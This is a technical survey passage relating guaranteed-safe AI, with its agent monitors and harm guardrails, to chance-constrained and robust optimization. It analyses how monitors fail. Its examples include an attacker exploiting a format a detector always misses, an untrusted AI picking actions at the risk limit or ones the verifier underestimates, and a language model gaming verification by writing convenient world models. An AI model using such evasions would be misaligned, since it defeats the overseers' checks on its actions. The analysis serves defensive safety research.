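AI agents that can read files and send emails may leak confidential data. A monitor can check each action against a security policy before the agent carries it out, but existing monitors need yes-or-no facts, and the detectors that supply these facts make mistakes. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show that rounding each probability to yes or no can make the monitor underestimate risk. In one example, a detector gives two messages a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information. With a 50% cutoff, the monitor treats both as safe, although the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

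Multiplying the probabilities as if the errors were independent can be just as misleading. Suppose a company runs two detectors on every outgoing file, and each misses 10% of confidential files. If their errors are independent, both miss the same file only 1% of the time. But if the detectors were trained on similar examples, they may miss the same unusual formats, and the share of confidential files that both miss could be as high as 10%. A company with a 5% limit would approve the system if it assumed independence, though the true risk could be twice the limit. In the paper's own example, an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, and the second run misses everything the first one missed.

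Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a distributionally robust chance constraint whose ambiguity set contains every joint distribution that agrees with the events' individual probabilities, whatever the correlation. For two events, the worst-case probability that both happen is the smaller of their probabilities, and the union bound gives the worst-case probability that at least one happens.

They apply this to an agent that redacts file A, merges it with file B and emails the result. File A is sensitive with probability 90%, redaction fails with probability 10%, and file B is sensitive with probability 20%. In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive, and B is sensitive only when the redacted A is not. The probability of a leak is then 10% + 20% = 30%, compared with 27.2% if the three events are independent. If the company blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more, the robust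 monitor, which uses the worst-case probability, blocks the email, but a monitor that assumes independence allows it.

Finding the exact worst case for a longer task requires one variable for every combination of facts, which is more than a billion variables for 30 facts. The researchers instead solve a much smaller problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs. Its answer is provably never below the exact worst case, so the monitor may block more than necessary but never less. Engineers who know how some errors are correlated can add those correlations to the problem to get a tighter bound.

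The tests used shell commands and agent runs from two benchmarks, excluding tasks too complex for the exact calculation. With a 20% risk limit, a monitor that assumed independence blocked 60% of the actions it should have on one benchmark and 88% on the other. The robust monitor blocked all of them and no others, and took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per task.

The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random and counted an action as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the limit, so these figures don't measure real leaks. The theorem guarantees that the robust monitor catches every violation defined this way. The more informative results are that the approximation rarely blocked actions unnecessarily and was fast enough to use while an agent works.

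Engineers would define harm by writing the security policy as formal rules. They would bound each tool's failure rate by running it on labelled files and computing an upper confidence limit. Each limit has its own probability β of being wrong, and these probabilities add up. If ten tools are each tested at 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence in the overall result.

The bound also becomes useless in long tasks, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge, because it can reach 100%, as the union bound did for 20 hours at 5% risk each. A more serious weakness is their assumption that attackers cannot influence when the tools fail. An attacker who finds one format that a detector always misses can use it every time, which raises the miss rate from 10% to 100%. The bound allows for every possible correlation between failures, but it is unreliable if the individual probabilities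 are wrong.

### Statistical bounds for robot policies

A developer can often run a robot's policy many times in simulation. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) treat each complete run as one observation, however complicated the robot is, and use the runs to bound the probability of failure, the average cost, the Value-at-Risk and the CVaR. For example, if a simulated hand drops an egg in two of 500 runs, the developer can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1.7%.

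The Value-at-Risk bound uses the same reasoning as setting a reserve equal to the largest of 90 imbalances. Vincent and colleagues trace it to 1945 and claim as new only its application to robot policies. The bound holds for any distribution of costs, while the standard CVaR bounds need a limit on the largest possible cost or on how heavy the tail is.

Developers often train several policies and deploy the one with the best test results, which invalidates the ordinary bound. Suppose 100 policies each fail slightly more than 5% of the time. Each has almost a 1% chance of completing 90 runs without a failure, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one does and the developer certifies an unsafe policy. Vincent and colleagues point out that some earlier work on choosing the least risky controller did not account for this problem, and they demonstrate the correction on a simulated robot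 hand with 20 degrees of freedom. Dividing β by 100 is enough, by the union bound, and only doubles the runs per policy from 90 to 180.

The basic bounds assume that runs are i.i.d. and that the simulator exactly matches the conditions the robot will meet. Vincent and colleagues calculate how much confidence the developer loses when the simulator differs from reality by a given amount, and how to restore it. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than two percentage points between simulation and reality. A cost that the real robot exceeds in 5% of runs might then be exceeded in only 3% of simulated runs. In that case, the chance that the largest of 90 simulated costs reaches that level falls from 99% to about 94%, and the developer needs 152 runs to restore the original confidence.

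The developer defines harm by writing a cost or constraint function, such as whether the robot falls or drops an object, and the computer evaluates it on every run. Labelling is therefore consistent and takes little effort, but harms that the simulator doesn't represent are never labelled. The developer also has to choose the tolerance for differences between simulation and reality, and more simulation cannot show whether two percentage points is enough. Vincent and colleagues note that their bounds also apply to repeated trials on a physical robot. These trials need no simulator, but 152 of them take far longer than simulated runs and may break the robot.

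## Shifting distributions, reacting environments and rare harms

Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which the system will operate. A developer who allows for a two-percentage-point difference between simulator and reality is assuming a limit on this shift. Such a limit is easy to use in calculations, but someone has to justify it.

### Adding the shift to the risk level

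Let P be the distribution behind the past data and Q the one the system will face. If their total variation distance is at most ρ (the Greek letter rho), then

Q(shortfall) ≤ P(shortfall) + ρ ≤ ε + ρ.

If past data support a 5% limit on shortfalls and ρ is two percentage points, the future shortfall rate is at most 7%. As with the total variation ambiguity set, an operator who still wants 5% has to aim for 3% under P. With a normal distribution, this raises the reserve from 164.5 to 188 MW. Jiang and Guan's *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (2013) derives the same subtraction for chance constraints. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves it for conformal prediction, both for the average error rate and for the version with a confidence parameter.

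Even a modest change in the distribution can use up most of the 5%. If the mean imbalance rises by 10 MW and nothing else changes, ρ is 4%. The 164.5 MW reserve then falls short in 6.1% of hours, although the bound allows for 9%. To keep shortfalls to 5% of hours, an operator who knew the new distribution exactly would hold 174.5 MW. She would hold 232 MW if she knew only ρ, and 406 MW if she knew only that the Wasserstein distance was at most 10 MW.

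When the distribution drifts steadily, old data can do more harm than good. For independent observations, *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a bound on the error rate that rises by twice the average total variation distance between the past observations and the next one. If this distance grows by 0.01 percentage points for every hour of age, a record of 99 hours adds one percentage point to the bound. A full year of records adds 88 points, which makes the bound useless. After an abrupt change, according to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the loss of coverage is small only once many observations have been collected since the change.

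### Why past data cannot supply the limit

A record of the past contains no observations from Q, so it is compatible with any value of ρ up to 1. The operator can assume that the future will drift no faster than the past did, but cannot confirm this from the record.

Observations from both distributions would not be enough either, as Hore and Barber (2026) prove for continuous distributions in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. Two samples from such distributions almost never share a value, so the data cannot rule out that P and Q have no outcomes in common, which would make their total variation distance 1. A 95% upper bound that is valid for all distributions must therefore equal 1 at least 95% of the time, even if P and Q are identical. Blurring both distributions with the same random noise makes a useful bound possible,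 but only for the blurred distributions.

An operator with fresh data can test her reserve directly on the new hours, so she doesn't need the distance. The result stays valid until the distribution changes again. Vincent and colleagues also use a narrower measure than total variation, the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of exceeding each cost level. An operator can bound this distance from samples without assumptions about the distributions' shape, and it is enough for a single reserve.

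Tests on robots show that a bound can fail when conditions leave the range of the data. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates a rule for when a learned robot policy should decline to act, with a 5% limit on violations. The median violation rate was 2.7% in the original conditions and between 3.8% and 4.4% after three kinds of change. It reached 8.7% when a noise parameter went beyond its calibrated range, and 11.2% when the noise rose further. The rate stayed under the limit after the milder changes because it had started 2.3 percentage points below it.

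Adaptive conformal prediction does not require a limit on how far the distribution shifts. It raises the threshold after an error and lowers it slightly after each success. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls it the least restrictive approach but notes that its guarantees are weaker and asymptotic. Because they concern the share of errors over a long period, the method suits an operator who sees each error soon and can tolerate it, but it cannot guarantee that a harm never happens.

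### When the decision changes the distribution

A decision can shift the distribution. Suppose electricity retailers forecast their demand less carefully when they know the operator holds more reserve, and each extra 10 MW of reserve raises the standard deviation of the imbalance by 2 MW. With 100 MW of reserve, the standard deviation is 100 MW. The operator repeatedly measures the standard deviation and buys the reserve that would have met the 5% limit.

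| Reserve held | Resulting standard deviation | Hours with a shortfall | Next reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100 MW | 15.9% | 164.5 MW |
| 164.5 MW | 112.9 MW | 7.3% | 185.7 MW |
| 185.7 MW | 117.1 MW | 5.6% | 192.7 MW |
| 192.7 MW | 118.5 MW | 5.2% | 195.0 MW |

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, write the chance constraint for such cases as

P_x(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε,

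where P_x is the decision-dependent distribution, the one that decision x brings about. They look for a "performative solution", a decision that is the cheapest safe choice under its own distribution. In this example it is 196 MW.

Their algorithm follows the table's steps using samples. The planner implements a decision, collects scenarios from the resulting distribution, finds the cheapest decision that satisfies all of them, and repeats. The usual scenario theorem applies in each round, but only to the distribution that the previous decision produced. It would certify 164.5 MW for a standard deviation of 100 MW, but not for the standard deviation of 112.9 MW that results from choosing 164.5 MW.

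The safety of the final decision therefore depends on a separate theorem that shows the decisions converge. The theorem assumes a suitably convex problem, fresh i.i.d. scenarios in every round, and a reaction smooth and weak enough that successive decisions move closer together. If the standard deviation rose by more than 6.1 MW for each extra 10 MW of reserve, no amount of reserve would be enough.

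Zhu and Han also assume that the scenario solution approaches the exact one as the sample grows. This assumption fails in the reserve example, because the largest of N imbalances keeps rising with N. With 270 scenarios per round, the reserve would settle around 500 MW instead of 196 MW, and larger samples would push it higher. Discarding a suitable share of the scenarios would avoid this.

They apply the method to a filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. In the simulation, the filter and the prompts settle into a stable state. However, the formula for the attackers' response moves malicious prompts further onto the blocked side, which makes them easier to filter, so the example provides little evidence about real attackers.

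*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger guarantee. Its method starts from a threshold so strict that it causes no losses, then relaxes it in steps. Before each step, the method adds two margins to the measured loss, one for sampling error and one for the reaction. The second margin equals a constant τ times the size of the step. With probability at least 1 − β, every threshold used then meets the limit under the distribution it produces. The grid operator could start with 400 MW and work down through 263, 218 and 203 MW without ever exceeding 5%.

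The constant τ must be at least as large as the fastest rate at which the distribution of losses can react. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is typically unknown and suggest choosing a high enough value based on knowledge of the field. In their credit-scoring experiment, they programmed the applicants' reaction, so they could check that the rate was at most 1.38. At that rate, relaxing the threshold by 0.05 requires a margin of 6.9 percentage points. This seems workable for applicants who adjust gradually, but an attacker who discovers a new trick may react abruptly to a tiny change, and then no finite τ is large enough.

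### The optimizer's curse

Deploying the best of 100 robot policies invalidated the ordinary bound, and searching over many actions also invalidates it, even if nobody reacts to the search. Suppose a controller compares 1,000 plans by simulating each for 200 independent hours, and every plan has a true shortfall risk of 5% per hour. A typical plan has ten shortfalls, but there is a 90% chance that the best one has at most two, which makes its risk look like 1% or less. For a plan with two shortfalls, the ordinary calculation gives 99% confidence that the risk is below 4.2%, although the true risk of every plan is 5%.

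This is the optimizer's curse, a term that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler. More data make the error smaller, but the controller may be just as likely to err. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability of being too optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows.

If sampling noise is the only problem, a uniform bound or a test on fresh data is a good remedy. Using a uniform bound by dividing β by 1,000, as for the robot policies, raises the upper limit for a plan with two shortfalls from 4.2% to 8.0%, and the higher limit is correct. The scenario theorem and the larger Wasserstein radius also account for the search over plans. In a test on 200 hours of fresh data, the chosen plan would have about ten shortfalls.

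Fresh simulations do not help when the model is wrong. Suppose a world model correctly assigns a 1% risk of a blackout to 999 actions but assigns zero risk to one other action that causes a blackout half the time. Picking an action at random would cause a blackout 1.05% of the time, so the model looks accurate on average. But a controller that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk will choose the dangerous one every time, and more simulations from the same model will still show no risk.

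Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* how large this error can be in a realistic problem. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment, but evaluating the optimized policy with a fitted model still showed an employment gain of about 60%. Evaluating the policy with a second model trained on separate data does not solve the problem in general, because both models can share a bias. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers they examined, 53 relied on model-based evaluation.

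They prefer estimates from real outcomes, reweighted to match the new policy's choices. These estimates are valid if the earlier policy chose actions at random with known probabilities, but they can be very imprecise when there are many possible actions. Dangerous actions also pose an ethical problem, because somebody must already have tried them to produce real outcomes.

Learned world models have the same weakness. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They add that models trained to predict rewards may discard facts that matter for safety, and that errors can accumulate over imagined sequences of events. If each one-hour prediction is within 0.1 percentage points of the true distribution in total variation, the predicted risk over 24 hours can be wrong by up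 to 2.4 percentage points. The 0.1-point limit must hold in every state the controller might reach, including those with little training data.

### Harms too rare to test for

The zero-failure test needs about 13.8 million independent trials to show, with β = 10⁻⁶, that a harm has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶. At one trial an hour, this would take 1,577 years. Even a system ten times safer than required would have a 75% chance of failing at least once during the test.

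A simulator can run millions of trials, but the shift between simulator and reality must also be tiny. Allowing for an error of one in a million in the simulator's probability of harm would use up the entire risk level.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated trials by drawing from a distribution that makes failures common, then multiplying each failure by the ratio of its original density to its new one. For example, the normally distributed imbalance has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 475 MW. If the analyst centres the draws on 475 MW instead of 0, 10,000 draws estimate this probability to within about 2%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.9 billion draws for the same precision.

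Weighted sampling also assumes that the original distribution is right in the tail. If the true standard deviation is 110 MW, the probability is about eight times higher, and this error cannot be detected from the weighted draws. The new distribution must also cover every important kind of failure. If it rarely produces one of them, the estimate can look precise but be far too low.

Extreme value theory instead extrapolates from the largest real observations. For many distributions, the excess over a high level u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution,

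P(ξ > u + y) ≈ P(ξ > u) × (1 + ky/s)^(−1/k),

where s sets the scale and k determines how heavy the tail is. At k = 0 the tail is exponential.

A year of hourly data contains about 438 imbalances above 164.5 MW. Under the normal distribution, they exceed that level by 42 MW on average. If that average is held fixed, the one-in-a-million reserve is 468 MW for k = −0.1, 617 MW for k = 0 and 898 MW for k = 0.1. Even if all 438 observations were independent, the 95% margin of error for k would be about ±0.1, so the data can hardly distinguish these cases. The method also assumes that extreme imbalances have the same causes as moderate ones, so it would miss the rare 4,000 MW failure if the record contained no sign of it.

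A structural model breaks a rare harm into more common events that engineers can test. Suppose a blackout requires a generator, its backup and an emergency disconnection system to fail in the same hour. If each fails at most 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the risk is at most one in a million. If β is split equally among the three parts, checking the 1% limit with the zero-failure test takes 1,484 trials for each part, or 4,452 in total.

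This saving requires the failures to be independent and the list of ways a blackout can happen to be complete. If the failures tend to happen together, as mortgage defaults did in 2008, the individual tests show only that the risk is at most 1%, which is 10,000 times the limit. Instead of assuming independence, engineers can measure conditional probabilities, for example by testing the backup under the conditions that make the generator fail, but they have to know what those conditions are. If storms disable all three parts in one hour out of 10,000, the risk is at least 100 times the limit, and testing each part separately in good weather would not reveal it.

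## What guaranteed-safe AI adds to the existing methods

In the central case, a harm bound computed from a world model is the worst-case violation probability of a chance constraint. The table matches the terms of the two fields. Neither operations researchers nor advocates of guaranteed-safe AI appear to have published this comparison, so it is an interpretation of their definitions, not an established result.

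| Guaranteed-safe AI | Chance-constrained optimization | Reserve example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Decision x | Amount of reserve |
| Course of events | Uncertain quantity ξ | Imbalance |
| World model that returns a set | Ambiguity set | Every distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 MW |
| Safety specification | Constraint g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 | Imbalance no larger than the reserve |
| Verifier's upper bound | Bound on the worst-case violation probability | 5% for a reserve of 436 MW |
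| Permissible values | Risk level ε | At most 5% |

The world model returns a set of distributions for a single step, while an ambiguity set has to contain distributions over complete histories. To build the ambiguity set from the world model, we fix a policy and pick one distribution from the model's set at every step. Each possible series of picks gives one distribution over complete histories, and together these form the ambiguity set. Because the formal definition gives each state and action its own set, this is the rectangular form used in robust Markov decision processes.

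Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also covers guarantees weaker than a worst-case bound. A sound upper bound on the worst case can be written exactly in the older notation.

### The guardrail as a chance constraint

The guardrail from Bengio and colleagues fits too. After t observations it keeps a set 𝒫 of plausible theories, and it allows an action x if

max P(harm | x) ≤ ε, with the maximum over all P in 𝒫.

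Let g(x, ξ) equal 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The test then requires P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε for every P in 𝒫, which is a distributionally robust chance constraint. The confidence parameter β works as it does for a Wasserstein ball.

In the example where a controller wants to switch off a power line for maintenance, the ambiguity set is the set of theories that the guardrail keeps. Bengio and colleagues say that risk-management practice inspired their question, so the resemblance is not entirely a coincidence.

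### Bayesian ambiguity sets

Operations researchers had already built ambiguity sets from Bayesian posteriors. *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals* (Chen, Ma and Ji, 2023) requires a chance constraint to hold under every distribution whose parameters lie in a credible set, a region that contains the true parameters with a stated posterior probability. This is the same test the guardrail applies, except that the family of theories is continuous.

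Suppose the operator knows that imbalances are normal with a standard deviation of 100 MW, but not their mean. With a flat prior and 100 independent hourly imbalances that average zero, the posterior for the mean is normal with a standard deviation of 10 MW. The 95% credible interval runs from −19.6 to 19.6 MW, so she needs 164.5 + 19.6 = 184.1 MW of reserve. Chen and colleagues then turn the chance constraint into an ordinary robust one, which here means covering every imbalance up to 184.1 MW. Their method requires i.i.d. data, a known family of distributions, and a constraint function that is concave in the uncertain quantity. The guardrail needs none of these, but it assumes a countable list of theories that includes the true one.

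Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, asked how small such a set can be. A credible region has to contain the true parameters, but guaranteeing a single constraint doesn't require that. If the constraint is concave in the parameters, the parameter values that break it form a convex region. When the decision satisfies the constraint throughout the ambiguity set, a plane separates that region from the set. The posterior probability of breaking the constraint is therefore at most the posterior probability that the parameters lie beyond the plane.

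With a large sample, the posterior is approximately normal, so for β = 5% the set needs a radius of only 1.645 posterior standard deviations, regardless of the number of parameters. A region that contains 95% of the posterior needs a radius of 4.3 with ten parameters and 11.2 with 100. Gupta proves that the excess grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters, and that the smaller set's advantage disappears if it must also protect a certain convex quadratic constraint. Applying his reasoning to the reserve example lowers the requirement from 184.1 to 181 MW, because only a higher mean can cause extra shortfalls.

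The smaller set comes with a different guarantee. Gupta explains the difference with an inventory manager who stocks many products and limits the chance of running out of each. Under a frequentist guarantee, her stock will meet the limit for at least a share 1 − β of products with the same true demand but different sales records. Under a posterior guarantee, the share is taken over products with the same sales record but different true demand. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) also defines both guarantees and builds its set from the posterior one.

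The difference matters for the maintenance example, where the four theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% and blackout probabilities of 1%, 2%, 8% and 40%. The posterior probability that the true risk is at most 2% is 95%, so a posterior guarantee at β = 5% gives a bound of 2%, while the guardrail gives 8%. At β = 1%, the posterior guarantee gives 8% and the guardrail gives 40%.

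The guardrail is more cautious because its guarantee is frequentist. The guarantee holds whichever theory is true, provided the true theory had at least the prior probability used to set α, the guardrail's cutoff for dropping theories. The posterior guarantee is right on average only if the prior matches how often each theory is true. Nobody could defend such a prior for an AI system in an unfamiliar setting, so the extra caution seems justified. Gupta shows that his smaller sets often have good frequentist properties too when samples are large, but this result depends on the true distribution belonging to the assumed family.

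Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, address the case where the true distribution isn't among the candidates. They put a separate ambiguity set around each candidate distribution, find the worst case in each set, and average the worst cases using the posterior. Suppose each grid theory may understate the probability of any outcome by up to a factor of two. The four worst-case probabilities are then 2%, 4%, 16% and 80%, and their posterior average is 3.8%, compared with 1.9% without this allowance.

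This is less cautious than the guardrail about which theory is right, but it makes more allowance for the possibility that none of them is exactly right. A guardrail could combine the two by computing the worst case around each plausible theory and taking the maximum, which gives 16% at β = 5%. Allowing for error in each theory would not by itself restore the proof, because an approximately correct theory could still drop out of the plausible set as data accumulate.

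Other versions build a single set around the posterior as a whole. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) defines one set of distributions that are close to the posterior average of the models, and another of distributions whose average distance from the models is small. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) gives a closed-form dual for many common families of distributions, which makes the worst case easy to compute. In both constructions, a theory with a posterior of 1% has little influence on the set. That is reasonable for an inventory problem but could be dangerous when the theory predicts a catastrophe.

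### Richer descriptions of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a reward function typically can't express, including counterfactuals and temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events. In the two-state grid model, for example, an operator might require a strained grid to become calm again within two hours with probability at least 95%. The quick repair restores calm in that time at least 97% of the time. The slow repair, repeated if necessary, does so only 62% of the time, although it causes fewer blackouts in any single hour.

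"Calm within two hours" is an event defined on a two-hour history, so this requirement is still a chance constraint. Dalrymple and colleagues cite probabilistic computation tree logic, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, as a logic for such statements. It expresses requirements precisely enough for software to check them, but it comes from computer science, not from guaranteed-safe AI. It also doesn't make the planning easy. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that learning to satisfy a general objective in linear temporal logic is intractable, and recommends a discounted logic instead.

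Counterfactual specifications change the constraint more. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition, based on work by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in which an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the operator cuts off a town for an hour to prevent a regional blackout. The town is worse off than usual, but the cut was not harmful compared with doing nothing if doing nothing would have left the town without power for a day. It would still count as harmful if the operator could have used reserve power instead.

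Unlike an ordinary constraint, this one depends on what would have happened under other actions as well as on what did happen. If the world model specifies how every action would turn out for each value of ξ, we can still write the definition as a function g(x, ξ) and put a chance constraint on it. The difficulty is then in specifying the ambiguity set. Suppose each of two control settings leads to a shortage in 5% of hours. The chosen setting may cause shortages that the other would have avoided in anywhere from 0% to 5% of hours, depending on how much their bad hours overlap. The operator can run only one setting at a time, so records of outcomes alone can't determine the overlap. A robust bound therefore has to allow for every possible overlap, just as a robust security monitor allows for every correlation between detectors.

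Guaranteed-safe AI attempts to formalize specifications written in ordinary language, a task operations research has mostly left to the modeller, but it does not yet have a method that works. Bengio and colleagues propose to represent the ambiguity of such a specification with a distribution over formal interpretations. Their theorem needs only a process that produces information about harm, and they leave that process to future work. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may match human judgement in normal conditions but stop matching it once a system optimizes against the proxy.

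They also require a specification's value to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and gains nothing by going further. Chance constraints already work this way. Once the reserve meets the 5% limit, a larger one does not satisfy the constraint any better.

### Dependent data and repeated checks

The guardrail's bound holds at every step and doesn't require i.i.d. data. The proof uses Ville's inequality, from 1939. Bengio and colleagues describe their key result about the true theory as a variant of a 2022 theorem by Cohen and colleagues. Statisticians have also worked since the 1960s on confidence sequences, series of confidence intervals that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − β.

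A confidence sequence can require only about twice as much data as a single check planned in advance. To claim 99% confidence that shortfalls occur at most 5% of the time, the operator needs 90 independent hours without a shortfall if she fixes the date of the check beforehand. If she wants to check every hour for a year and splits the 1% error probability β equally among the 8,760 checks, she needs 267 hours. With a confidence sequence based on a uniform prior for the shortfall rate, she needs 193 hours, and the guarantee holds however long she keeps checking.

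Few of the optimization methods offer this. The scenario theorem covers one sample of fixed size. Stochastic barrier functions rest on a similar argument but assume a known model of the dynamics.

The guardrail requires a correct theory on its list rather than i.i.d. data. For a grid where neighbouring hours share the same weather, at least one theory has to model that weather. The contribution is to apply a known inequality to the harm from each proposed action, which is useful for an agent whose actions affect the data.

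### Actions from a system nobody trusts

In operations research, the planner usually chooses the decision and the method guarantees it. A gatekeeper only has to accept or reject a decision from another system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that their approach therefore doesn't depend on how the AI system was built or whether people can interpret it.

A distributionally robust constraint can already do this, because whether a decision satisfies it doesn't depend on who proposed the decision. AI research has closer precedents. Bengio and colleagues compare their guardrail to probabilistic shielding, which blocks actions that are too risky in a Markov decision process, and note that their bound doesn't require knowledge of the true model. Delgrange describes safe policy improvement, where a learner keeps a set of world models consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it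 can certify that the policy improves on a baseline under all of them. This is the same worst-case test, with the baseline policy in place of a fixed ε.

Guaranteed-safe AI addresses a different threat. A solver that minimizes the cost of reserve does not search for ways to cause a blackout, but an AI system might search for harmful actions that pass the test. If the set of theories contains the true one and the calculation is exact, this search fails because the bound covers every action. With an approximate calculation, the system may find the actions whose risk the verifier most underestimates.

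Some danger remains even with an exact calculation. Suppose the gatekeeper allows any action with a risk of up to 1%, and most ordinary actions carry a risk of 0.01%. A hundred ordinary actions have about a 1% chance of causing harm. A malicious system could always choose actions at the 1% limit, and a hundred of those could have a 63% chance of causing harm. A gatekeeper for an untrusted system therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as a limit per action. Chance constraints over a whole period already limit total risk.

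### Certificates that others can check

Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that outsiders can check. They expect this to let regulators and the public challenge a developer's assumptions, and to help states coordinate even when they don't trust each other. Nuclear treaties have similarly relied on the parties' ability to verify compliance.

Optimization has produced checkable certificates for decades through duality. The derivation of the 436 MW reserve, for example, comes down to a single function,

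q(ξ) = ((ξ + 22.9)/458.8)².

The dual solution is a function whose average is 5% for every distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 MW, and that average is never less than the probability of a shortfall. Finding the function may take a solver, but a sceptic can check it with a few lines of arithmetic, without trusting the solver.

Problems with yes-or-no variables need longer certificates. The solver splits the problem into branches, and the certificate has to show that the branches cover every case and give a valid bound for each. In 2017 Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy published VIPR, a format for these certificates, along with a separate program to check them. Most practical solvers don't produce such certificates, and they round their calculations. If a solver treats 0.00001 as zero, a constraint with a large constant M of 10,000 can be wrong by 0.1 MW. An error that small hardly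 matters for a reserve, but rounding errors could decide the result when the risk level is one in a million.

Checkable certificates therefore predate guaranteed-safe AI, and so does their main weakness. The sceptic can check everything about q except whether the standard deviation really is 100 MW. Dalrymple and colleagues want to widen the scope with proofs that cover software, learned components and perhaps the hardware underneath, built up from smaller proofs about the parts. They report that such proofs take a great deal of work even for fairly simple properties of software, and they rely on AI to reduce that work.

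### World models written by AI

Data can determine the parameters of an ambiguity set, but people usually decide what belongs in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of the model as programs that describe how likely different events are. They rank world models from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator trained on data is at Level 1. A model that human experts have fully audited is at Level 3, and one proved consistent with physical laws is at Level 4.

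Delgrange describes how an AI agent might build such a model while working. The agent explores an unfamiliar environment, and a language model proposes a specification and writes a program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. A model checker tests the program against the specification and reports any counterexamples. The language model revises the program, and the agent uses it to plan and collect more data. In his example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked, and the language model rewrites the specification and the world model so that the robot can go around it.

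The loop in this research proposal has a weakness, because the model checker compares the program with the specification and has no access to the warehouse. Delgrange suggests rewarding the language model for programs that pass verification, but this could teach it to write programs in which the corridors are always empty, since those would pass most easily. Comparison with real observations would correct the mistake only where the robot has been. Delgrange recognises the danger of unvisited places, such as a shortcut that looks safe to the robot because it has never seen the forklifts that use it. He wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified.

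Of the five additions, this one has the least precedent in operations research. It could also matter most, because the worst errors at UBS came from positions to which its risk models assigned almost no risk. An AI assistant that read the contracts might have flagged the losses missing from those models, or it might have accepted the AAA ratings, as the bank's own staff did. No experiment has yet tested which is more likely.

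### What the older methods provide

The older methods find good decisions as well as rejecting bad ones. When the guardrail in the exploding-bandit experiment rejected every arm, the episode ended. In contrast, a grid operator whose plan fails a chance constraint can use the solver to find the cheapest plan that passes. The solution also shows how much more reserve a lower risk requires. Under a normal distribution, for example, lowering the accepted risk from 5% to 4.9% takes about 1 MW more.

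Existing methods let an operator calculate, before she collects any data, how many scenarios she needs. Robust optimization also has formulas that need no sampling. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, gives one that converts the size of the region a plan must withstand into a probability.

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports that, under suitable assumptions about the disturbances, a plan that withstands every disturbance within an ellipsoid of radius Ω violates its constraint with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). For the normal imbalance, limiting this probability to 5% gives Ω = 2.45 and a reserve of 245 MW, and limiting it to one in a million gives a reserve of 526 MW.

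The guardrail has no comparable formula for when it will stop being too cautious. If all four grid theories start with equal probability and β is 5%, a false theory that differs from the truth by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 per hour drops out after about 44 hours on average. But the operator doesn't know the divergence, and a false theory that differs from the truth only about untried actions never drops out.

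The existing methods also have a computational advantage. Bienstock and colleagues planned dispatch for the Polish grid in about half a minute. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail only on a small simulated game, and they note that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

Finally, banks and grid operators have used probabilistic limits for decades, and the serious failures in that time show which assumptions break first. Guaranteed-safe AI has no such track record yet.

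### Old mathematics or a new programme?

A sceptic could reasonably call guaranteed-safe AI a new name for existing methods. Its central test is a distributionally robust chance constraint, its bound for dependent data comes from a 1939 inequality, and duality provided checkable certificates long before anyone proposed them for AI. On this view, the new names do some harm because they hide existing explanations of why small risk levels need so much data and how a bound fails when the model omits a loss.

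The 2024 position paper gives this view some support. Its survey of existing work covers computational learning theory, formal verification of AI systems, program synthesis, model-based reasoning and planning, probabilistic programming, safety engineering, and boxing methods, which restrict an AI system's contact with the world. The survey does not cover chance-constrained or robust optimization, and the reference list contains none of that field's standard works, such as those by Charnes and Cooper, Scarf, or Calafiore and Campi. The paper does cite research on sets of probabilities from decision theory and computer science, so its idea of an ambiguity set came from those fields instead.

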